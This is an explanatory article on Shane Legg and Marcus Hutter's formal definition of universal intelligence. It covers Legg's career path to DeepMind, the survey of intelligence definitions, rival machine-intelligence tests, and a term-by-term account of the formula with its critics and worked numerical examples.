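# Shane Legg's universal intelligence and machine superintelligence: the definition, the thesis, the critics and the link to DeepMind

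## Legg's path to the problem, and the ideas needed to follow it

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Between 2005 and 2008, he and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, published a formula for what they called universal intelligence, which gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, a single number for its intelligence. The formula adds up the reward the agent would earn in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Legg's doctoral thesis combined the formula with proofs about what learning programs can and cannot do, and ended with a case for studying machines far more intelligent than people.

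Researchers still argue about the formula, partly because it is exact enough for a critic to point to the term that seems wrong. Most definitions of intelligence are a sentence of ordinary prose, which a critic can only call vague. Researchers also argue about it because Legg later helped found DeepMind, which set out to build general learning agents, and they wonder how much the theory had to do with that.

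### From Rotorua to London

Legg taught himself to program. He told the NZ Herald that he built a chess program from an encyclopaedia article he found in the Rotorua public library. The article described alpha-beta search, a method for skipping moves that cannot affect the result. He studied at the University of Waikato and then at the University of Auckland, where he wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction under the mathematician Cristian Calude. Solomonoff induction is an ideal but uncomputable method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. USI (2024), the university in Lugano that later awarded his doctorate, dates both degrees to 1996, but Legg cites the master's thesis as 1997. He knew the mathematics behind universal intelligence some years before he encountered the problem of using it to define intelligence.

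He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. One of them was Webmind, the New York firm of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which closed on 2 April 2001, as Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recorded a week later. The connection outlasted the company. When Goertzel needed a title for a book on machines that could think broadly, and feared that "Real AI" would cause too much of a row, Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers not loving the phrase but liking the alternatives less. (He later learned that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used it earlier.)

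Legg returned to academia in 2003, at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA) near Lugano. Hutter worked there and had recently described AIXI, an ideal, uncomputable agent that uses Solomonoff-style prediction to plan for the most reward. According to the university's notice, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg defended his thesis on 17 June 2008 before a committee that included Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. The thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

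Legg then spent a year at the Swiss Finance Institute working on models of human decision-making, before taking a post at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. Some accounts call the Gatsby post a fellowship, but a seminar announcement from the Oxford Martin School, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), lists him as a postdoctoral research associate. In his talk that March, he argued that neuroscience findings about the brain's architecture offered useful design ideas for artificial general intelligence, a departure from the pure theory of his thesis. By then he had met Demis Hassabis, with whom he would found DeepMind that year.

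### The papers, and who did what

Legg and Hutter (2005) first published the measure in a two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*. The popular science press noticed it immediately. Legg told Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, that the response had been "very positive", and that the critics he had met objected on principle to defining intelligence with a formula, not to anything specific in this one. Critics later raised more specific objections.

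Legg and Hutter's eight-page version, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), followed in April. It set out the formula and applied it to a handful of example agents. Working alone, Legg proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that powerful general prediction algorithms exist but have to be highly complex. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an article in *Minds and Machines*, gives the full treatment of the measure and also surveys psychologists' definitions of intelligence and rival tests for machines. The thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), draws on these papers for three of its seven chapters: the survey of definitions and tests, the measure, and the limits of computable prediction. Two more chapters are based on other joint papers by Legg and Hutter, and the remaining two, an introduction to AIXI and the closing discussion,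 were largely new.

In the preface to his thesis, Legg is unusually careful about credit. He credits Hutter with AIXI and with the proofs that it learns to behave optimally wherever a general agent can. Hutter had also defined an order relation that ranks any two agents by intelligence, and Legg and Hutter describe universal intelligence as a derivative of it. Legg claims the specific formulation of the measure, the survey of definitions and tests, the classification of the environments in which AIXI succeeds, the main theorems on the limits of computable prediction, and the closing discussion of superintelligence, which he had not published before. For the chapter on a learning rule that sets its own learning rate, Hutter derived the rule in handwritten notes, and Legg checked the proofs, chose the most promising candidate and tested it.

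So the formula draws on the work of both men. Hutter had a theory of the best possible agent, and Legg used it to develop a measure of intelligence for all other agents.

### Agent, environment and reward

The formula rests on a simple picture of two things exchanging signals. The *agent* is whatever receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, and it can be as large as a world or as small as a game of noughts and crosses. They take turns, with the environment going first. It sends an observation and a *reward*, which is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing; the agent replies with an action; the environment sends the next observation and reward, and so on. The record of all this is the history, which Legg and Hutter write as

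o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

with *o* for observations, *r* for rewards and *a* for actions. Each reward is a fraction between 0 and 1.

Formally, an agent is a rule for choosing actions, written π. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₂ after the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history. The notation is the same whether the agent is made of neurons or silicon, and however it arrives at its choices.

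The smallest example in the 2006 paper has two actions, 0 and 1, and nothing to observe. The environment returns the agent's last action as its next reward. An agent that always plays 1 gets the full reward every time, while an agent that picks at random averages a half. The agent isn't told this rule, so it has to learn from its rewards that 1 is the better action.

In Legg and Hutter's view, intelligence shows only when an agent has a goal to pursue, so a general test needs a way to tell the agent what its goal is. They use rewards for this. Language would work for people, but not for a dog, and perhaps not for a machine. Building the goal in from the start would limit each agent to one goal. Rewards avoid both problems. An animal trainer can use treats to teach almost any trick, even though the animal only ever wants more treats. In the same way, the agent's goal is always to collect reward,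 and the designer of the environment decides what earns it.

In discussing tests on animals, Legg and Hutter note the drawback that learning what the task is and solving it become hard to tell apart. A low score may mean only that the subject never worked out what the experimenter wanted.

It may also seem odd that the reward comes from outside the agent, since the pain of touching a hot stove comes from how people are built, not from the stove. Legg and Hutter agree, and say the most accurate model would have three parts, with a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the world. For convenience, they treat this system as part of the environment. They cannot let the agent control it, because the perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward for ever and do nothing else.

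### Measuring simplicity

The formula gives simpler environments more weight, so it requires a number for how simple each environment is. Legg and Hutter base that number on the length of computer programs.

A Turing machine is a mathematical idealisation of a computer, with a fixed set of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on. A *universal Turing machine* can run any program, because it can read a description of any other Turing machine and imitate it. It is equivalent to an ordinary computer that has infinite memory and never breaks down, which is how Legg suggests thinking of it. There are many universal machines, just as there are many programming languages, and a task that takes ten lines in one language may take thirty in another. Measuring the length of a program therefore requires fixing one universal machine, called the reference machine.

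The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce it. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because a program for it needs only an instruction to print a zero, an instruction to repeat, and the number one trillion, which fits into 40 bits. A record of a trillion coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is the same length but almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole record.

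Counting makes "almost certainly" precise. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So nearly all strings are close to incompressible, and fewer than one in 2²⁰ (about one in a million) has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

A sequence can look random without being complex, though. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as one likes. Legg estimates that this program would be at least ten times as long as a one-line C program that prints 1s forever, but even ten lines is very short.

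The record of a trillion coin flips is complex, but the rule "each bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance" is very short. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), depends on its rule and is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities in μ. An environment that behaves randomly can therefore be among the simplest.

An object's complexity, K, depends on the choice of reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it is first given a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program, whatever the object. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible when K is a trillion bits, but when K is only a few dozen bits, the translator can be much larger than K itself.

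The more basic difficulty is that no program can compute K. An upper limit is easy to find by compressing the string, since K can be no larger than the compressed file plus the decompressor. But to show that no shorter program would do, one would have to run all the shorter programs and see what they print, and some of them keep running. Such a program might be about to print the string, or it might never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs eventually halt.

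A short argument shows that no cleverer method can get round this. Suppose a program could compute K. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. This second program would be short, since it consists of the first program, a loop and the number one billion. Yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program of a billion bits or fewer can print. (If the first program were longer than a billion bits, a larger number would do, because large round numbers take few bits to write down.) So the first program cannot exist. In practice people estimate K with compression software, and the estimate can be too high but never too low.

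### Occam's razor as a number

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 58. It is less mysterious than it looks. It is the obvious rule, 2k, plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), and that second part is zero for each of the first four terms. Replace the 2 in front of the brackets with any other number and the series continues differently again. The data fit infinitely many rules, and no amount of staring at 2, 4, 6, 8 will rule out the odd ones.

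People answer 10 anyway, because they prefer the simplest rule that fits. This preference is called Occam's razor, after the medieval friar William of Ockham. Legg pairs it with the older advice of the Greek philosopher Epicurus to keep every explanation consistent with the facts. The two principles can be combined by giving some weight to every rule that fits, and more weight to simpler ones.

Kolmogorov complexity gives a way to set the weights. A rule with complexity K gets the weight 2⁻ᴷ, which halves with every extra bit. If the shortest program for "go up by two" took 40 bits and the shortest program for the polynomial took 100, the first would get 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times the weight of the second. The polynomial's weight is tiny but not zero, so the polynomial would remain a candidate if a fifth term of 58 ruled out "go up by two".

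Each extra bit halves a rule's weight because the weight is the chance of producing the rule's shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit. For a program of *n* bits, that chance is 2⁻ⁿ. The weights also have to add up to something finite, which equal weights would not, because there are infinitely many rules. Legg and Hutter ensure this by using a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. However many programs such a machine has, their weights never add up to more than 1. If the only valid programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, for instance, their weights would be ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which add up to exactly 1.

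In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, these weights express how plausible each explanation is before any data come in. Legg and Hutter also use them to score a test, giving each environment the weight 2⁻ᴷ, which determines how much the agent's success there adds to its score. They argue that a sound test of intelligence should, on average, reward an agent for using Occam's razor, as an examiner already does by marking 10 correct and 58 wrong.

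## The informal definition: achieving goals in a wide range of environments

The simplicity weights determine how much each environment counts towards an agent's score. Legg and Hutter's reason for calling that score intelligence is a plain-English definition, which they defended before turning it into mathematics: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their two-page 2005 paper already used this definition, with "general ability" where later versions have "ability".

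### From seventy definitions to one

The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that there seemed to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked to define it. Legg and Hutter (2007) thought it too pessimistic to conclude, as some people have, that nobody will ever define it fully. To show how much the experts had in common, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists "70-odd" definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own.

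Three features recur in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment. It relates to how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and to how well it adapts to different goals and environments. The goal can vary, since one person may want good grades and another to play basketball.

The "wide range" is included because many of the definitions stress learning and experience. An agent that knew its environment completely would have nothing to learn, so intelligence must be the ability to cope with situations the agent cannot fully anticipate. In Legg and Hutter's example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if the rules changed, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

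The survey is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. In the full article, Legg and Hutter derive their sentence from ten psychologists' definitions, chosen because they took a similar view. They then argue that other definitions, which stress different things, are each either compatible with theirs or not much of a definition. This shows that their reading is mainstream, but not that the experts agree on it. The similar wording that other AI researchers had already used probably helps their case more. In 1995 David Fogel called a system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments".

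### What the other definitions add

Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought the core of intelligence was judgement, or "good sense". David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard, described intelligence as an ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Both men included how an intelligent person thinks. Legg and Hutter keep Wechsler's purpose and effectiveness but leave out rational thinking.

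Legg and Hutter treat a statement signed by 52 experts in the same way. It lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. They argue that an agent without one of these would do worse in some environments, so their definition already covers them. The definition also allows for abilities that people don't have. However, it doesn't specify what to look for inside a machine. Ricardo Gudwin, one of the AI researchers in the survey, wanted to judge systems partly by their architecture, but Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

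John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, comes closer in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational" presumably excludes things like strength and money, which also help people achieve goals. Legg and Hutter's informal definition has no such qualifier, so read literally, it implies that winning the lottery makes a person more intelligent. Their formula mostly avoids this problem because it places every agent in the same environments with the same choice of actions.

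McCarthy did not think his own definition was enough. Asked whether there was a solid definition that didn't depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by judging an agent only by what it achieves.

Other AI researchers emphasize difficulty over breadth. Marvin Minsky described intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and Goertzel described it as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Legg replies in his thesis that an agent able to achieve truly complex goals could arguably achieve simple ones too, which would make the two views equivalent. That is hard to reconcile with Deep Blue, which played chess superbly but could do nothing simpler, so breadth seems to be a separate requirement.

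In his 1923 article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. He meant this seriously, as a narrow starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He had noticed that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on another. Results from tests of a single skill, such as arithmetic or verbal reasoning, agree less closely. The usual explanation was that each of these tests draws partly on a special ability and partly on a common factor, intelligence, and that the special abilities cancel out when psychologists combine many tests.

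Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments serves a similar purpose, since an agent may succeed in one environment through a special skill but can hardly have a separate skill for each of them. But Boring's definition does not carry over to machines, because the correlations between tests come from people, and a program that does well on one test may fail the next. Boring said that a maze or a puzzle box could not count as an intelligence test for animals until someone had found the correlations.

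### Knowledge, learning and present skill

In 1921 another psychologist, V. A. C. Henmon, defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. For them, knowledge counts toward intelligence only when an agent can use it to get something done, although they accept that some environments demand a lot of knowledge.

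Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which makes it entirely a matter of learning. Whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how far one accepts this definition, because the child learns faster, but the adult can do more and makes fewer errors of reasoning.

Legg and Hutter see this as a disagreement about time. If an agent has to solve a problem immediately, its success depends on experience. With unlimited time, it can try possible solutions one by one, which takes very little intelligence. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

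That is closer to Woodrow's definition than to Henmon's, but it doesn't fully separate learning from skill. In any one environment, an agent that already knows what to do will collect its reward sooner than one that has to find out, and an observer who sees only the rewards may not be able to tell prior knowledge from very fast learning. Requiring success in a wide range of environments also helps here, because no agent is likely to know in advance how to handle all of them.

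Standard IQ tests mix the capacity to learn with what a person has already learned. They are static, meaning they set one-off problems, so a person with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may score badly. Some psychologists have proposed dynamic tests, in which the tester acts as a teacher, setting a series of problems and giving feedback after each attempt. These take more of the tester's time and leave more room for the tester's biases, and they have not caught on. When the test is for a machine, a program can act as the tester, much as an environment does in Legg and Hutter's scheme.

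### A definition is not a test

Nobody can test an agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition of intelligence doesn't also have to be a test of it, and they compare intelligence with randomness.

Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random, in Per Martin-Löf's sense, when it has no significant regularity, or equivalently when no program can compress it significantly. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people check for a long list of them. A sequence that passes may still have a pattern that the list misses.

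Suppose someone defined randomness as passing the tests on the list. Anyone who knew the list could then construct a sequence that followed a regular pattern and still passed every test, and it would be random by definition. A definition of intelligence based on a fixed set of tests would invite the same trick. Legg and Hutter would rather define the idea as strongly and cleanly as they can, and then look for better tests. (Legg later built one, AIQ, with Joel Veness.)

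The comparison with randomness is a good argument for keeping definitions and tests apart, but it gives less support to this particular definition. Having no pattern and being incompressible seem like different ideas, yet they apply to the same sequences, which is a good sign that they capture something real. Legg and Hutter have no evidence that strong for intelligence, and their case depends largely on how well their definition fits what experts had already said.

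### The rival tests

By 2007, researchers had proposed at least ten ways to test machine intelligence, but Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that few people in the field knew of any except the Turing test and its variants.

In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Philosophers have objected that a machine could pass without being intelligent, for instance by using an impossibly large table of answers. Legg and Hutter point out that this objection would apply to any test based only on behaviour, including theirs. The more common complaint is that an intelligent machine could fail. To pass, it has to make typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, which makes this a test of humanness. McCarthy thought a machine that passed should certainly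 count as intelligent, but that failing proved nothing. The result also depends on the judges. In one contest, they took a woman for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

Legg and Hutter added that AI systems were a long way from passing an unrestricted Turing test, so it gave researchers little guidance. Since then, language models have passed a standard version of it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23%. These results support the complaint about humanness, because GPT-4.5 seemed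 human more often than the real people did, even though it can't be more human than they are.

Matthew Mahoney proposed replacing the conversation in the Turing test with text compression. To compress text well, a program has to predict what comes next, which takes some grasp of grammar, the argument and the world. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people predicted text well enough to imply about 1 bit. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would know which replies a person was likely to give, and so could pass a Turing test.

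Legg and Hutter doubted that a strong compressor would easily turn into a general AI. They also noted that a young child, who knows a lot about getting by in the world, would be very bad at compressing an encyclopaedia. Their doubt about compressors looks weaker now, because language models like GPT-4.5 get most of their ability from learning to predict text, although they need further training to be useful.

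Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski called an agent intelligent if and only if it excelled at all established, validated psychological tests of human intelligence. But those tests rely on the test-taker having more than a set of tricks for answering IQ questions. A computer might have only the tricks, and in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program that could get a respectable IQ score. IQ also compares a person with other people, so it would be a poor scale for machines that might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude.

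The test most closely related to universal intelligence is the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s. Its questions resemble those in an IQ test. In one, the test-taker has to give the next letter after a, d, g, j, which is m. A harder sequence is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The letters in odd positions go backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and those in even positions move forwards two at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

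The C-Test is distinctive because each item has a calculated complexity, 9 for the first of these and 12 for the second. Hernández-Orallo calculated it with a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity, devised by Leonid Levin, that also counts running time. He made sure that each item had one answer much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine matter less. People's scores on the C-Test correlate with their IQ scores. As far as Legg and Hutter knew, no other formal definition of intelligence had yet produced a usable test.

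Legg and Hutter's main objection to the C-Test is that it is passive. The letter sequences stay the same whatever the agent answers, so an agent that predicts very well but cannot act could still score highly. They write that success in the real world requires an agent to be "more than an insightful spectator". Universal intelligence extends the C-Test to environments that respond to the agent, much as AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action.

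### Scoring the proposals

Legg and Hutter rated eleven proposals, including their own, on twelve properties. These are their ratings for the five main ones:

| Property | Turing test | Text compression | Psychometric tests | C-Test | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: captures intelligence itself | debatable | debatable | yes | debatable | yes |
| Informative: gives a score, not just a pass | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
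| Wide range: from very low to superhuman | no | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| General: applies to anything from a fly to an algorithm | no | debatable | yes | debatable | yes |
| Dynamic: measures learning over time | debatable | no | unknown | no | yes |
| Unbiased: favours no culture or species | no | debatable | debatable | yes | yes |
| Fundamental: won't need changing as technology does | no | debatable | no | yes | yes |
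| Formal: precisely specified | no | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| Objective: needs no human judges | no | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| Fully defined: leaves no parts open | debatable | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| Universal: not centred on humans | no | debatable | no | yes | yes |
| Practical: quick and automatic | debatable | yes | debatable | yes | no |

Universal intelligence gets eleven out of twelve, but Legg and Hutter chose both the properties and the ratings, and they admit that some of the ratings are debatable. Several properties also overlap. Almost any mathematical formula is formal, objective and fully defined, so it earns three marks for much the same reason. Legg seems to have noticed this, because the version in his thesis merges "formal" with "objective" and drops "universal".

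Universal intelligence gets its only "no" for practicality, where the C-Test gets a "yes". Legg and Hutter class their proposal as a definition and the Turing test as a test, so the table partly compares different kinds of thing.

The "yes" for "unbiased" is the hardest to accept, and "debatable" would have been a fairer mark. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple, but acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution.

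## The formula for universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter turn their sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a single sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Υ(π), written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. V(π, μ) is the agent's *value* in the environment μ, meaning its expected total reward there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its simplicity weight. E is the set of environments included in the sum. Υ(π) is the agent's value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, added up over all the environments in E.

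The most common objection Legg and Hutter met at conferences was that the formula was obviously wrong, and one of them chased a critic out of the building and down the street to find out why. The next most common was that everyone already knew it. They partly accept this second objection, because anyone who thinks of AI as agents learning from reward can get to the equation fairly directly by adding Occam's razor and a little complexity theory. But each term involved a choice, and other choices would give agents different scores.

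### Rewards now and rewards later

Rewards arrive one step at a time, and V combines them into one number. Legg and Hutter compare two agents in the same environment. A quick agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. An explorer spends 80 steps trying things out, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up around step 640, and after 1,000 steps it leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards.

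Researchers usually discount future rewards by a rate, γ, between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward *i* steps ahead by γ to the power *i*, so distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 steps away. The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), here 20 steps, and it will not plan much further ahead than that. Any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Five steps are enough for noughts and crosses, where neither player makes more than five moves, but not for chess.

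The discount rate can also determine which agent scores higher. If the discounted totals are scaled so that a perfect record scores 1, the quick agent scores 0.9 for every value of γ, while the explorer scores 0.21 when γ is 0.95 and 0.94 when γ is 0.999. The explorer does better only when the horizon is longer than about 600 steps. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence that did not vary with γ.

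They considered dividing the reward at step *i* by *i*² instead. The horizon then grows with the agent's age: after 100 steps, about half of the remaining weight falls on the next 100. They found this appealing, because people of age *k* don't usually plan more than about *k* years ahead. But they preferred a simpler solution, which was to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The sum is then always finite, and no discount is necessary:

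V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ 1

Each environment has its own reward schedule. One may give half of its reward at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on, while another may give all of it at the billionth step. E contains both, so the formula has no single horizon.

The cap rules out many ordinary examples, including some of Legg and Hutter's own. The game that returns the agent's last action as its reward would pay out without limit. So would their Two Coins Game, in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. (The probabilities they print for this game also add up to more than 1.)

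A version that stays within the cap could give a reward of 2⁻ᵏ for a correct guess in round *k* (½, then ¼, then ⅛). Two fair coins show no heads with probability ¼, one head with probability ½ and two heads with probability ¼. An agent that always guesses one head has a value of ½, an agent that always guesses two has ¼, and an agent that guesses at random has ⅓. If the coins land heads more than two-thirds of the time, two becomes the better guess. But the agent has to discover this while the rewards are halving, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the total reward is left. If the reward in round *k* were 1/(k(k+1)) instead, the total would still be 1, but an eleventh would remain after ten rounds, so learning would be worth more. The two reward schedules define different environments, each with its own weight in the formula.

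A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, describes the cap as a way of discounting the future. That seems right, because the cap removes the free parameter but makes the preference between early and late rewards depend on which reward schedules take the fewest bits to describe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses an explicit discount factor to make it clear that the sum converges, which brings back the parameter that Legg and Hutter had removed.

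Others have objected that rewards in the real universe need not be capped. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe itself does not define rewards for a particular agent. The cap applies only to the goal system, the part of the environment that gives rewards.

### Why environments must be computable

An environment is computable if some program can work out the probability of each observation and reward after any history. Legg and Hutter wanted E to be as large as possible, but they limited it to computable environments. Most rules that assign such probabilities cannot be written down, because there are more rules than finite descriptions. Without a program for the environment, no computer could test an agent in it, and the agent would usually find little structure to learn. The environment would also have no weight, because K(μ) is the length of a program that computes μ.

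There are still infinitely many computable environments, with no limit on their complexity. They include games of chance, since only the probabilities have to be computable, not the outcomes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a somewhat larger set that also includes environments that may stop responding partway through, as if the agent had died.

The physical universe may not be computable, and some people believe on philosophical grounds, such as the need for free will, that it is not. Legg and Hutter answer that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics. Chaotic systems can be extremely hard to simulate, and quantum computers can solve some problems faster, but an ordinary computer with enough time could do the same calculations. If someone discovered an uncomputable process, one could rebuild the definition on a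 richer model of computation. Even without that change, an agent that coped with a wide range of computable environments would probably do well in a universe that computable laws describe so accurately.

### Why they cannot all count equally

Equal weights would add up to infinity here, as they would for the rules that fit a number series, and they can fail even when the number of environments is finite. Take all the one-step games with two actions, A and B, where each action gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four such games: neither action gives a reward of 1, only A does, only B does, or both do. An agent gets a reward of 1 in two of the four, whichever action it chooses. The same problem arises in longer games if the set includes every possible way of assigning rewards to histories. Any pattern the agent has noticed breaks in as many environments as it continues in, so learning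 is useless and every agent has the same average reward.

Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems, and Edmonds argued that they make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their formula doesn't use. The reply is correct, but it means that their measure depends on the weights being unequal. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) adapts the measure to machines with a finite number of internal states and proves a No Free Lunch result for that version.

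The weights therefore have to favour some environments over others. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want to reward the use of Occam's razor, though they also give an example in which using it gets a player killed. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note, and anyone who answers no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will be answering yes every time. In round 13, the questioner shoots anyone who answers yes, so a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

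Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows. The formula's weights favor the same answer. E contains counterparts of both the deadly game and a harmless version, but a program for the deadly one needs an extra rule for round 13. If that rule took 15 more bits, the harmless game would count 32,768 times as much, and a player who answers "yes" would score much higher overall.

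### Complexity, not difficulty

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which every action earns the maximum reward. The agent probably couldn't predict what it will see next, but it could do nothing and still get a perfect score. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. By that measure, this environment is as easy as possible, even though its K is high.

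The formula gives less weight to more complex environments, so a very complex one counts for very little. Legg and Hutter justify this by treating Occam's razor as a principle about which description of the world is likely to be true, not about which is useful for getting reward. An agent that follows the principle expects simple environments to be more common than complex ones. The test has to give simple environments more weight to reward the agent for this on average.

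Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argues for using difficulty instead. In his C-Test, the rule behind a letter sequence is both the task and the solution, but the two can differ once an environment responds to the agent's actions. He notes that the complexity of an environment is roughly an upper limit on the complexity of an acceptable solution, which may be far simpler. He therefore disputes Legg and Hutter's view that their measure extends the C-Test, which organises its questions by difficulty.

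He also objects that easy problems get more weight than hard ones, when most examiners would do the opposite or at least weight all levels of difficulty equally. With equal weights, someone who solved everything up to level 20 would score twice as much as someone who stopped at level 10. He proposes sorting tasks by the complexity of their simplest acceptable solution, averaging the agent's results at each level, and only then deciding how much each level should count.

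Hernández-Orallo's scheme is closer to what people usually want from an exam. Legg and Hutter's formula instead measures how much reward an agent can expect in an unknown environment if simple environments are more likely. Their argument for it is sound if you accept that a test of intelligence should match the expectations of an ideal reasoner, but they give little reason to accept that. Legg later acknowledged that weighting by the simplest good solution might have some merit.

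### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist does perfectly in the most complex one and badly in the other two. A generalist does fairly well in the two simpler ones and badly in the third.

| Complexity K | Weight | Specialist's value | Adds to score | Generalist's value | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
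| 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.6 | 0.0188 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| **Total** | | | **about 0.017** | | **about 0.094** |

The generalist scores more than five times as much as the specialist. The specialist's perfect record in the third environment adds less than 0.001 to its score, and the specialist would gain more by improving from 0.1 to 0.11 in the simplest environment. These numbers are only an illustration. The real values of K are unknown, and a program for any interesting environment would be much longer than ten bits.

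The agent's universal intelligence is also the reward it would collect on average if it were placed in an environment chosen at random, with each environment's weight as its probability. If the weights add up to less than 1, there is some chance that no environment is chosen and the agent gets nothing. Since no environment gives a total reward of more than 1, the score always lies between 0 and 1.

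Each complex environment has little weight, but there can be many of them. If the example had another 99 environments of complexity 10, and the specialist scored 1 and the generalist 0.2 in each, the two agents would tie, and a hundred more such environments would put the specialist ahead.

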